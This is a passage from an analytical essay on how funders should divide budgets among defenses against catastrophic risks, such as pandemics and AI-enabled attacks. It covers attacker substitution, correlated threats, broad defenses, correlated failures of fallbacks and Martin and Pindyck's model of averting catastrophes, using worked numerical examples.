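Real funders can also sign binding agreements, which the students couldn't. In the game with thresholds between 100 and 200, if all ten players could pledge 20 chips each on condition that everyone else did the same, each would end up €14 better off than if nobody contributed. Such an agreement has to cover the highest threshold anyone takes seriously, so better research on a defense can reduce the amount its funders need to raise. Narrowing the range to 145–155 would cut the total from 200 chips to 155 and the cost to each player from €11 to about €6.50.

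## Attackers who switch to what is left undefended

The argument for concentrating a budget assumes that the benefits of separate defenses can be added together. This is often roughly true for accidents and natural outbreaks. If one country closes its live-animal markets, a bat virus doesn't become more likely to infect people in another. But an attacker who wants to start an outbreak and finds one method blocked can try another, so the harm a defense prevents depends on which other methods are still available.

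### Defending against chance and against choice

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how to divide a limited budget among several sites when either chance or an enemy decides which site is hit. It assumes that each dollar spent at a site removes the same amount of damage until none is left. When chance decides, the money should go where it prevents the most expected damage, but when an enemy decides, it should go to whichever site would suffer most from an attack, to reduce the damage from the worst possible attack.

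*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) restates the case of an enemy who chooses where to attack as a formula. Suppose an attack on site *i* would do damage *b*ᵢ if nobody defended it, and each dollar spent there removes *a*ᵢ of that damage. The defender picks a damage level θ so that the budget is used up by spending (*b*ᵢ − θ)/*a*ᵢ on every site where *b*ᵢ is greater than θ and nothing on the rest.

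Suppose a funder has $10 million to protect two power stations. Losing station A would cause 100 units of harm, and losing station B would cause 60. Each $1 million spent on a station reduces its potential harm by 10 units. In one version, a flood will hit exactly one station, with a 40% chance of hitting A and a 60% chance of hitting B. In the other, a saboteur will attack whichever station would suffer more harm.

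| Plan | Spending on A | Spending on B | Expected harm from the flood | Harm from the saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against the flood | $4 million | $6 million | 24 | 60 |
| Full protection of A | $10 million | $0 | 36 | 60 |
| In proportion to the possible harm | $6.25 million | $3.75 million | 28.5 | 37.5 |
| Equal remaining harm | $7 million | $3 million | 30 | 30 |

If the defender fully protects A, the more valuable station, the saboteur can still attack B and do 60 units of harm. Spending only the first $4 million on A would achieve just as much, because an attack on A would then do no more harm than one on B. Further spending helps only if it makes both stations safer. The third plan follows a common practice that Golany and colleagues found was not optimal in either case.

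Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, studied the same problem for a government facing terrorists. His central point, as Mathews and Lowenberg (2012) explain in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack*, is that guarding one site lowers the expected loss there but raises it at the other sites, because an attack on them becomes more likely. The government therefore has to limit the harm from the worst attack still open to the terrorists as much as it can.

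Equalizing can still leave some sites undefended. If the funder had a third station whose loss would cause 20 units of harm, that station would get no money, because the saboteur can already do 30 units of harm elsewhere. Mathews and Lowenberg show that a government may sensibly leave a site undefended even when it might be attacked. They also find that a government that knows which site the terrorists prize more should spend more there, even if it values the other site more.

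According to Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, protecting individual sites from attack tends to become less cost-effective as the number of sites grows, because attackers can redirect their effort. In one of their examples, a defender with a single site does best to spend one unit protecting it from attack and nothing protecting it from natural disasters. If there is also a second site that the attacker wants far more, the defender should spend nothing protecting the first site from attack, 0.4 units protecting it from disasters, and 0.5 units protecting the second site from attack.

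### When the sites have thresholds

These results may not hold for defenses with thresholds, because the models leave thresholds out. Golany and his co-authors assume constant returns up to full protection. Zhuang and Bier assume diminishing returns and acknowledge that this may be wrong if a defense needs some minimum investment before it becomes cost-effective.

Suppose instead that an attack on either of two identical sites would cause 100 units of harm. Protecting one site completely costs $10 million, but the first $5 million prevents only 10 units of harm. If a funder with $10 million protects one site completely, an informed attacker will attack the other and cause 100 units of harm. Splitting the money evenly reduces the harm to 90 units, whichever site is attacked. The first $10 million therefore prevents at most 10 units of harm, and a second $10 million prevents the other 90. The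 threshold that matters to the funder is the $20 million needed to protect both sites, twice the threshold for one.

Equalizing is still the better plan if the $10 million is divided openly, but it is hardly worth the money. The funder can do much better by choosing one site with a coin toss, protecting it completely and keeping the choice secret. The attacker then has a 50% chance of picking the protected site, and expected harm falls to 50. Thresholds can therefore justify concentrating money even against an attacker who chooses its target, if the attacker doesn't know which site is protected. Mathews and Lowenberg cite a similar argument by the economists Bernhardt and Polborn that when returns to defense don't diminish smoothly, a government that values two targets about equally may gain by hiding how it defends them. In models with smoother returns, a government may prefer attackers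 to see its defenses, because this steers them towards less valuable targets.

If a foundation announces which defenses it will complete, other funders can coordinate with it, but attackers can read the announcement too. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a related dilemma in which spending more on a weak site makes it safer but may also reveal that it is weak.

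### How much attackers have switched in the past

The best-known evidence comes from airport security. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how several kinds of attack changed after a new policy. Its statistical method analyzes them together, so it can detect a fall in one kind alongside a rise in another.

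Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, which suggests that a defense can sometimes prevent attacks it wasn't aimed at. But kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions," in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, became more common. Strengthening embassies led in the long run to fewer barricade missions but more assassinations. *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama article about Enders's work, reports that after American airports installed detectors in 1973, other complex attacks such as kidnappings replaced hijackings one for one.

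One-for-one replacement refers to the number of attacks. A kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of an airliner, so the detectors may still have prevented a good deal of harm. Quarterly totals also can't establish that the same groups switched. In Mexico, by comparison, displacement offset only about a fifth of the fall in thefts of visibly protected cars.

Illegal drugs provide better evidence on how long switching takes. In mid-1995, the US government closed down major suppliers of precursors, the chemicals from which producers make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next:

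| Measure | Change after the closure | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly recovered in 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Nearly recovered in 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Nearly recovered in 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but there was no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the initial success to the small number of distributors controlling the precursor trade, and infer from the recovery that producers eventually found substitutes. The benefit was still considerable. If hospital admissions halved at once and then rose steadily back to normal over 18 months, the closure prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions.

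Later rules targeted the cold medicines from which small producers extracted the same chemicals. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) compared states that introduced these rules at different times, and estimated that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter law that required a prescription for the medicines, and found no evidence that it affected methamphetamine prices. They think such laws can close small laboratories without changing drug use much, because production may move out of state. A funder who judged these laws by the number of laboratories closed would have greatly overestimated their effect on the supply of the drug.

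### Other routes to a pathogen

Someone who wants a dangerous virus has several ways to get one. The steep curve for DNA synthesis screening describes only one of them, buying gene-length DNA by mail. Even if screening closed that route completely, the total risk might not fall much.

Researchers compared more than 200 points at which defenders could intervene for the guide published by IFP, and found synthetic DNA the most promising, partly because nearly every method of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. Many of the other inputs matter only for a narrow class of threats. If suppliers restricted the genetically modified mice that some coronavirus research requires, for example, an attacker could choose a virus that doesn't need them. Some common supplies are also easy to replace. Amateur biologists already make their own version of a standard bacterial growth medium, using bodybuilding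 supplements for the protein.

But the same guide calls live pathogens a "comparably important chokepoint." Someone who gets a live sample from a collection can modify it, which is far easier than building a whole genome. IFP also wants to secure contract research organizations, which do laboratory work for paying clients, and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. An attacker could also use a benchtop synthesizer or join short strands that each look harmless. These are reasons to doubt that screening mail orders would be enough.

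The other routes matter more when an attacker is more likely to succeed by them. In an invented example, an attacker has a 30% chance of success by mail order and a 10% chance by each of two other routes, a contract laboratory and a benchtop machine. The attacker uses whichever available route is most likely to succeed. The table compares a world in which collections of live pathogens are poorly guarded, giving a 25% chance of success by that route, with one in which they are well guarded, giving 5%.

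| Routes that defenders close | Chance of success if collections are poorly guarded | Chance of success if collections are well guarded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Mail order | 25% | 10% |
| Collections | 30% | 30% |
| Mail order and collections | 10% | 10% |
| All four | 0% | 0% |

When collections are poorly guarded, closing mail order alone removes 5 percentage points of risk and closing collections alone removes none, but closing both removes 20. A funder who evaluated the two projects separately might reject both, as might happen with masks and air cleaning. Here the reason is that attackers choose between routes. The threshold applies to all the routes together, so fully funding one can still leave the funder well below it.

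Schneier (2008), a security writer, recommends a homeland security paper that goes further. It argues that protection makes sense only when defenders can extend it to a whole class of targets and when losing one target would have very large consequences. By that standard, a foundation should pay to close every route or none. That would be too strict in the table, where closing two of the four routes removes two thirds of the risk in either world.

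### What makes switching harder

The table assumes that every attacker can use every route, but attackers differ in skill and patience. Suppose 100 people plan to order dangerous DNA by mail, and 60 of them couldn't manage any other method. If the mail-order route is closed, the other 40 try to switch, but 10 of them give up or get caught while they look for new suppliers and learn new techniques. Closing the route therefore stops 70 of the 100.

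Stopping those 70 attackers may not remove 70% of the danger. Suppose each of the 60 less skilled attackers has a 1% chance of succeeding and each of the 40 skilled ones has a 10% chance. Stopping all 60 less skilled attackers and 10 of the skilled ones reduces the expected number of successful attacks from 4.6 to 3, or by 35%. The attackers most likely to find another route are probably also the most likely to succeed, so counting the attackers stopped exaggerates the benefit.

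AI could make that worse by helping less skilled people switch. If all 100 could use another route with the same odds as before, and a quarter of them still gave up or got caught, closing the mail-order route would prevent only 25% of successful attacks. IFP describes an eight-week laboratory trial that tested how much AI helped 153 biology novices. Language models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, but people with access to them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, so that result is only limited reassurance.

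Evidence from the drug market may overstate how fast such attackers would switch. Methamphetamine producers had customers, income and practice, and when one failed to find new chemicals, another could take over the business. A lone attacker has none of these advantages and risks being reported each time they approach a new supplier. However, a drug market that recovers halfway does half the damage, while one successful release of a pandemic virus could be enough to cause a pandemic.

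As with safeguards on AI models, even a temporary effect helps if defenders use the time. IFP presents screening as a way to gain time while vaccines, protective equipment and other countermeasures catch up. The methamphetamine market took eighteen months to recover, and a delay of that length would be useful to a program that was already stockpiling respirators but would do little for one that had not started.

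Defenders can also spend money on measures that attackers can't avoid by switching targets. Powell considers border defense and intelligence, which protect every site at once if they succeed. Zhuang and Bier say their doubts about hardening large numbers of targets don't extend to such measures. Cleaner indoor air has a similar advantage because it works however the attacker obtained the virus, although a well-informed attacker might look for a pathogen that spreads another way.

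The case for concentrating on one route is strongest when it is a chokepoint that almost every attacker has to pass through. This is more likely when there are few suppliers and poor substitutes. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarizes reporting by the *Oregonian*, attributes a sharp fall in methamphetamine arrests and emergency-room admissions in the late 1990s to international efforts to block imports of the drug's ingredients. Only nine factories in the world made those ingredients. Gene-length DNA has about 200 providers, so attackers have many more sources to try, though a national law can bind many of those providers at once.

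Having few suppliers isn't enough if attackers have a good alternative. Closing one route reduces attackers' chance of success by at most the difference between that route and the next best. In the table, when collections are well guarded, spending on mail-order screening keeps reducing risk until it has cut the chance of success by mail from 30% to 10%. That could justify a large grant for screening alone. When collections are poorly guarded, screening stops reducing risk once that chance falls to 25%. After that, the funder should pay for better security at the collections alongside any further screening.

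## Threats that arrive together

Even if attackers don't switch targets, the combined benefit of separate defenses may not equal the sum of their individual benefits, because the threats may tend to occur together. Zaremba warns that AI tools for biological research could make it easier to create a harmful pathogen, and that AI's ability to write code could endanger critical infrastructure. Both dangers grow as AI improves, so they could well become severe in the same decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the AI capabilities that help defenders in cybersecurity and biosecurity may also speed up attacks in both fields.

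Threats are correlated if each is more likely to occur when the others do. Correlation can weaken, strengthen or leave unchanged the case for completing a single defense, depending on how much worse two disasters are than one.

### How much worse two disasters are than one

Suppose that threats A and B each have a 10% chance of occurring. For each threat there is a defense that costs $100 million, stops that threat completely and does nothing about the other. Count the harm from one disaster as 1 and the harm from both as *m*, and let *j* be the chance that both occur. With no defenses, the expected harm is (0.20 − 2*j*) + *m*·*j*. With one defense, it is 0.10. The defense therefore prevents

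0.10 + (*m* − 2)·*j*

Adding the other defense always prevents the remaining 0.10. The table shows what one defense achieves alone.

| Chance that both threats occur | Two disasters are twice as bad as one | Two are no worse than one | Two are three times as bad as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (they never coincide) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 (they are independent) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
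| 0.10 (they always coincide) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |

If harms add up, correlation between them makes no difference to a funder who cares only about the expected total. Two $1 billion frauds cost $2 billion in total, whether they happen in the same week or ten years apart.

Harm is saturating if one disaster does nearly all the damage there is to do. Human extinction is the clearest example, since a second cause of extinction could add no further deaths. A smaller example is a region that needs both electricity and water to function, since losing either one stops it. When harm is saturating, correlation between threats makes a single defense less valuable, because the threat it stops is more likely to arrive with another that does the same damage.

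A funder who is averse to the worst outcomes may count two disasters as more than twice as bad as one. They may in fact be more than twice as bad if each leaves fewer people able to help with the other. A single defense is then worth more when the threats are correlated, because the double disaster it rules out is more likely. Such a funder has a good reason to complete one defense even if nobody pays for the other.

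Most AI risks that people call catastrophic probably don't saturate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks and defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Two disasters of that size are about twice as bad as one. Saturation matters most to funders mainly concerned with extinction or the collapse of civilization.

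### When the threshold belongs to the set

With saturating harm, a defense against A helps only if A would have occurred without B, because B alone would still cause the disaster. Complete protection against A therefore achieves less as the link between the threats gets stronger. Protection against B then adds the same 0.10 however strong the link is, because A can no longer cause the disaster.

When the two threats occur together with probability 0.05, the first $100 million removes 0.05 of risk and the next $100 million removes 0.10. Returns to the pair are convex, and the minimum effective scale is $200 million, twice the cost of either defense. If the threats always coincide, the return curve is a step, and spending only $100 million removes no risk. Correlation can therefore move the threshold from the single defense to the set. The argument for concentrating spending still holds, but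 it now applies to the whole set, because completing only one defense may achieve very little.

How far the threshold moves depends on how strongly the two threats are linked. Suppose AI progress determines how dangerous the future is, and the two threats are independent within any given future. In every row of the table, each threat has an overall chance of 10%.

| Futures in which the threats can occur | Chance of each threat in those futures | Chance that both occur | Risk removed by one defense |
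|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Half | 20% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| A quarter | 40% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| One in eight | 80% | 0.08 | 0.02 |

A common cause alone therefore does not remove most of the value of a single defense. If AI progress makes both threats 20% likely in half of all futures, one defense keeps eight ninths of the value it would have if the threats were independent. It loses most of its value only if AI progress makes both threats nearly certain in a few futures and impossible in the rest. If *r* is the chance that B occurs given that A does, one defense removes 0.10·(1 − *r*) of risk, so a funder needs to estimate *r*. A funder who thinks *r* is equally likely to be 20% or 80% can use the average, 50%, because the formula is linear.

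A funder also needs to know why the threats coincide. Suppose B happens only when A triggers it, as when a cyberattack on a laboratory lets a pathogen escape. Stopping A then also stops B, so a defense against A removes the whole 0.10. If some third factor caused both, records of past disasters would look the same, but stopping A alone would achieve nothing.

Estimates of the link are scarce. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody adopted new measures against them. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the less likely catastrophes happened only alongside the likeliest, it would be 21.5%, the chance of the likeliest alone. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the chance of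 at least one catastrophe, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

Some of that correlation arises because the risk categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapons risk. One defense would deal with that event, so a funder shouldn't treat it as two risks that need separate defenses.

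More detailed models may eventually improve estimates of *r*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a cyberattack into steps and estimates how AI changes each step, along with the number of attackers and how often they try. It proposes using the results to find bottlenecks and direct scarce defensive resources to them. Similar models of biological attacks could show whether the same AI ability removes the main obstacle to both kinds of attack, which would be better evidence than a general sense that AI makes everything more dangerous.

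### Dividing money within a set

A funder who can't afford complete protection against both threats might buy partial protection against each. Suppose that $50 million gives each defense a 50% chance of stopping its threat, independently of the other, and that the threats always coincide. With saturating harm, splitting $100 million between the defenses removes 0.025 of risk, because both work a quarter of the time. Spending it all to complete one defense removes none. The split is better but still poor, since $200 million would complete both defenses and remove 0.10. If $50 million gave each defense only a 10% chance of success, as on a steep S-shaped curve, the split would remove 0.001.

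A funder who counts two disasters as three times as bad as one should complete one defense rather than split the budget, because completing one leaves an expected harm of 0.10, compared with 0.125 for the split.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how best to divide resources among independent threats when a single disaster is enough to end humanity. The chance of survival is then the product of the chances of surviving each threat. In their example, where humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% of 40% is 3.6%, while 4% of 80% is 3.2%.

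Their rule gives each threat a ratio, called its complacency, which is the current chance of surviving the threat divided by how much spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance. The funder spends first on the threat with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and when it reaches the next lowest, the funder starts to divide money between the two threats.

For threats as unlikely as A and B, this rule usually concentrates the budget. Suppose the chance of surviving each is 90%, and the whole budget would raise that chance by 8 percentage points for B or 5 for A. Dividing 90 by these gains gives ratios of 11.25 for B and 18 for A. Spending everything on B raises its ratio only to 12.25, still below A's, so A gets nothing. A would get some money only if the whole budget could raise its survival chance by more than about 7.3 points, close to the 8 for B. Elga and colleagues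 assume that each dollar spent on a threat does as much as the one before, so their rule can favor concentration even when neither defense has a threshold.

People who face such choices tend to spread the money too evenly. In the first experiment by Elga and colleagues, 783 Americans each divided a hypothetical $100 million among three existential risks in six problems. They rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce more cheaply, but paid too little attention to how low the chance of survival already was. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the problems to emphasize survival. Professional grantmakers might do better, since the participants were members of the public doing a short online task and many of the hypothetical risks were far above 10%. Still, the result is a reason to distrust an even split chosen because it feels prudent.

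### Broad defenses

A broad defense works against several threats at once. Suppose such a defense has a 60% chance of stopping both threats A and B, and otherwise stops neither. The table shows how much this defense lowers the chance of disaster when harm is saturating.

| Chance that both threats occur | One threat-specific defense | One broad defense | Both threat-specific defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
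| 0.01 (independent) | 0.09 | 0.114 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 (always coincide) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Correlation between the threats makes a disaster less likely overall, which lowers the value of the broad defense, but it lowers the value of a single threat-specific defense by more. If the threats are independent, the broad defense has to work at least 47% of the time to beat one complete threat-specific defense. If the probability of both occurring is 0.05, the broad defense needs to work only a third of the time, and if the threats always coincide, any chance of success is enough.

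The 60% figure assumes that the broad defense either works against both threats or fails against both. If it had a separate 60% chance against each, it would remove 0.112 of risk when the threats are independent but only 0.036 when they always coincide, because it would then have to work against both.

Few defenses cover both pandemics and cyberattacks. Pathogen-agnostic defenses such as clean air protect against many diseases but not against malware. Safeguards on AI models might cover both. Saeri and colleagues observe that one AI system can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so measures applied to that system could reduce several risks at once. These safeguards work only until models without them become equally capable.

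Another candidate is the ability to cope with any disaster. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) argues that people's ability to act together matters for many, if not all, catastrophic risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its goals making institutions better able to recover from disruptions. Both ideas are sensible, but it would be hard to say how much any particular grant lowers the risk of a pandemic.

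A broad defense may also have a high threshold of its own. Suppose it costs $300 million and does nothing until somebody has paid the full amount. With only two threats, it is a poor choice, because $200 million buys complete protection from both. With four threats that always coincide, the best plan changes with the budget:

- With less than $300 million, no plan achieves anything.
- With $300 million, the broad defense removes 0.06 of risk, while three threat-specific defenses remove none.
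- With $400 million, all four threat-specific defenses remove the full 0.10.

The broad defense gives more protection per dollar once there are more than five such threats. It may also work against a threat that nobody thought to list, an advantage this calculation leaves out. A set of threat-specific defenses requires a complete list of threats, and one omission may be enough to defeat the whole set.

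### When the budget can't cover the set

A funder who can't complete a set or reach the threshold of a broad defense can look for a threat that is likely to arrive alone. Suppose threats A and B always arrive together, with a 10% chance, and an unrelated threat, C, has a 5% chance. Each defense again costs $100 million, and harm is saturating. With $100 million, the funder should protect against C, which removes 0.045 of risk, even though A and B are each twice as likely. With $200 million, the funder should instead protect against A and B, which removes 0.095. A funder who expects to have the second $100 million soon and can't take back the first grant therefore shouldn't start with C.

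A second option is to fund part of the set and rely on others for the rest. If AI progress makes threats A and B each 80% likely in one future in eight, a defense against A reduces total risk by only 0.02 if no one covers B, but by 0.10 if someone else already has. With a 50% chance that another funder will cover B, the average reduction is 0.06. A pledge to fund the defense against A only if someone else covers B would avoid most of the gamble.

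That requires knowing what other funders are doing. A July white paper by the Paris Peace Forum (2026) reports that no shared map exists of what has funding, what doesn't and where the most important gaps are. It describes the problem as less a shortage of money than how funders allocate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, finds that known investments in resilience are limited relative to the possible scale of the risks. Both could be right, since a field with too little money can also spend it badly. The *Singapore Consensus* lists preparation for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats as work for companies and governments, but doesn't show which defenses are worth little unless somebody also completes the others.

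The funder can also try to weaken the common cause. In the example with 80% threats, the total chance of disaster is 0.12, all of it in one future out of eight. Halving the chance of that future would remove 0.06 of risk, three times as much as a complete defense against A. The funder might attempt this by improving security at AI companies, or by delaying the release of a dangerous capability until defenders are ready. It is unclear whether $100 million could halve the chance, and the cost of such policy work is much harder to estimate than the cost of a stockpile of masks.

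### Defenses that fail together

Concentrating on a few defenses leaves a funder more exposed if one of them fails, which is a reason to pay for a fallback too. The fallback is worth much less if it fails under the same conditions as the defense it backs up.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this problem for methods of making AI systems behave safely. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that chance is 10%, and nine of the ten methods add nothing. Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven general ways they can fail, such as developers being unwilling to accept the cost of safety or AI abilities jumping suddenly. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these weaknesses, though not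 all. The analysis is theoretical, and nobody has measured the correlations.

The same reasoning applies to a law. Suppose a funder's main defense and its fallback both depend on one law, which has a 10% chance of repeal. Each defense has a 20% chance of failing, half from repeal and half from causes the other doesn't share. Both fail about 11% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent. A fallback that fails 40% of the time but doesn't need the law would be better, because both would fail only 8% of the time. Dung and Mai similarly advise researchers to prioritize methods that fail under different conditions, even if they are less reliable, and to keep some in reserve in case conditions change.

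Defenses can be weakened together when they depend on the same institution or supplier. Under the new federal policy on DNA synthesis screening in the United States, NIST tests both the screening tools and the companies that use them, so a funding shortage at NIST would weaken both checks. Similarly, if respirators and air filters need the same filter material, a shortage of it during a pandemic would delay both.

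AI adds another shared supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that financial firms have to prepare both for attackers who use AI and for failures of the AI they depend on. According to the paper, current practice is less developed for the second. If hospitals and power companies all use the same AI model to find software flaws, a flaw the model misses may remain unfixed in all of them.

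Some philosophers doubt that a fallback can ever be fully independent. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that measures to limit the damage from advanced AI face the same fallible bottlenecks as measures to prevent it. That seems right for defenses that rely on the same officials making good decisions under pressure, but it is less convincing for a respirator already in a nurse's locker, which can protect the nurse even if no one foresaw how the pathogen would escape.

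A shared dependency can be an advantage if the threats always coincide and harm is saturating. The funder then needs both defenses to work at once, so it is better for them to succeed and fail together. In the example of the law, both work 71% of the time, compared with 64% if they were independent. Dependence on one law is still bad for a defense and its fallback.

Removing a shared weakness can be the best use of a concentrated budget. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a defender who divides a fixed budget between detecting attacks and preventing them. Once attackers are capable enough, the best plan spends nothing on detection and puts every extra dollar into prevention and reducing firms' shared exposure. The more detection adds to the most extreme losses, the sooner the defender should abandon it. The result is a theorem about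 a simplified financial system, so it gives little reason to stop looking for outbreaks or intruders, but it shows that an all-or-nothing plan can be right even when neither option has a coverage threshold.

### When every project passes its own test

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give a different reason to leave some threats alone, one that applies even without thresholds or correlation. Averting a major catastrophe may cost so much that society becomes noticeably poorer, which would make any further spending a greater sacrifice.

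In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Averting one costs 35% of consumption both today and at that date. Welfare is −(1/*C*₀ + 1/*C*₁), where *C*₀ is consumption today and *C*₁ is consumption at the later date, so a given loss reduces welfare more when consumption is already low.

| Plan | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
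|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe, and the cost is 35%. But after averting one, it would give up only 33% of what remains to avert the other, which is less than the cost. Society should therefore avert exactly one, even though the two are identical.

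For the general case, let *w* be the largest share of consumption that society would give up to avert a catastrophe, *τ* the share it would actually have to give up, and *η* its aversion to risk, which is 2 in the example. Martin and Pindyck define the benefit and cost of each project as

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − *η*) − 1 and *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1 − *η*) − 1

The best set of projects maximizes 1 plus the sum of the benefits, divided by the product of the terms (1 + *K*). As they put it, benefits add but costs multiply. Once society has averted a catastrophe with benefit *B*₁, the next project is worthwhile only if its ratio of benefit to cost is greater than 1 + *B*₁.

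Choosing projects one at a time can therefore go wrong. In another of their examples, averting one catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while averting either of two others has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Averting only the first gives a value of 1.33, the highest for any single project. Averting all three gives 1.37, but averting only the two smaller ones gives 1.41. A planner who started with the best single project would miss the best plan. The same could happen with the step-shaped defenses under their fixed budget.

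Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven real threats, with numbers they stress are rough. Each is worth averting when considered alone. With *η* at 2, society should avert a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With *η* at 4, it should also avert the climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. Greater risk aversion gives more weight to rare but very severe events, and also makes each further sacrifice more painful.

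These results rest on different assumptions from the two-threat example. Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes arrive independently and can recur, and each one takes a share of whatever is left, so the harm doesn't saturate. An unaddressed threat therefore makes other defenses more valuable. Society would pay 33% of its consumption to avert a catastrophe if it were the only threat, and 40% if it also faced another. When harm does saturate, an independent second threat reduces the value of a defense from 0.10 to 0.09.

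Their model also strongly supports broad defenses, because a policy that averts two catastrophes brings both benefits for one cost. In the first example, a single project that cost 35% of consumption and averted both catastrophes would raise welfare to −3.08, far above any of the three plans in the table.

Finally, Martin and Pindyck's society chooses how much to spend instead of working within a fixed budget. Each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, and this limits its spending. A grant of $100 million has no visible effect on a country's consumption, so one foundation's projects barely interact in this way. Even spending $420 billion to clean the air in American buildings would take only 1% to 2% of a year's national output. But small programs can add up. If a government faced many identical threats, and would give up 2% of consumption to avert each one at a cost of 1.5%,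 it should avert only 17 of them if *η* is 2, and only six if *η* is 4.
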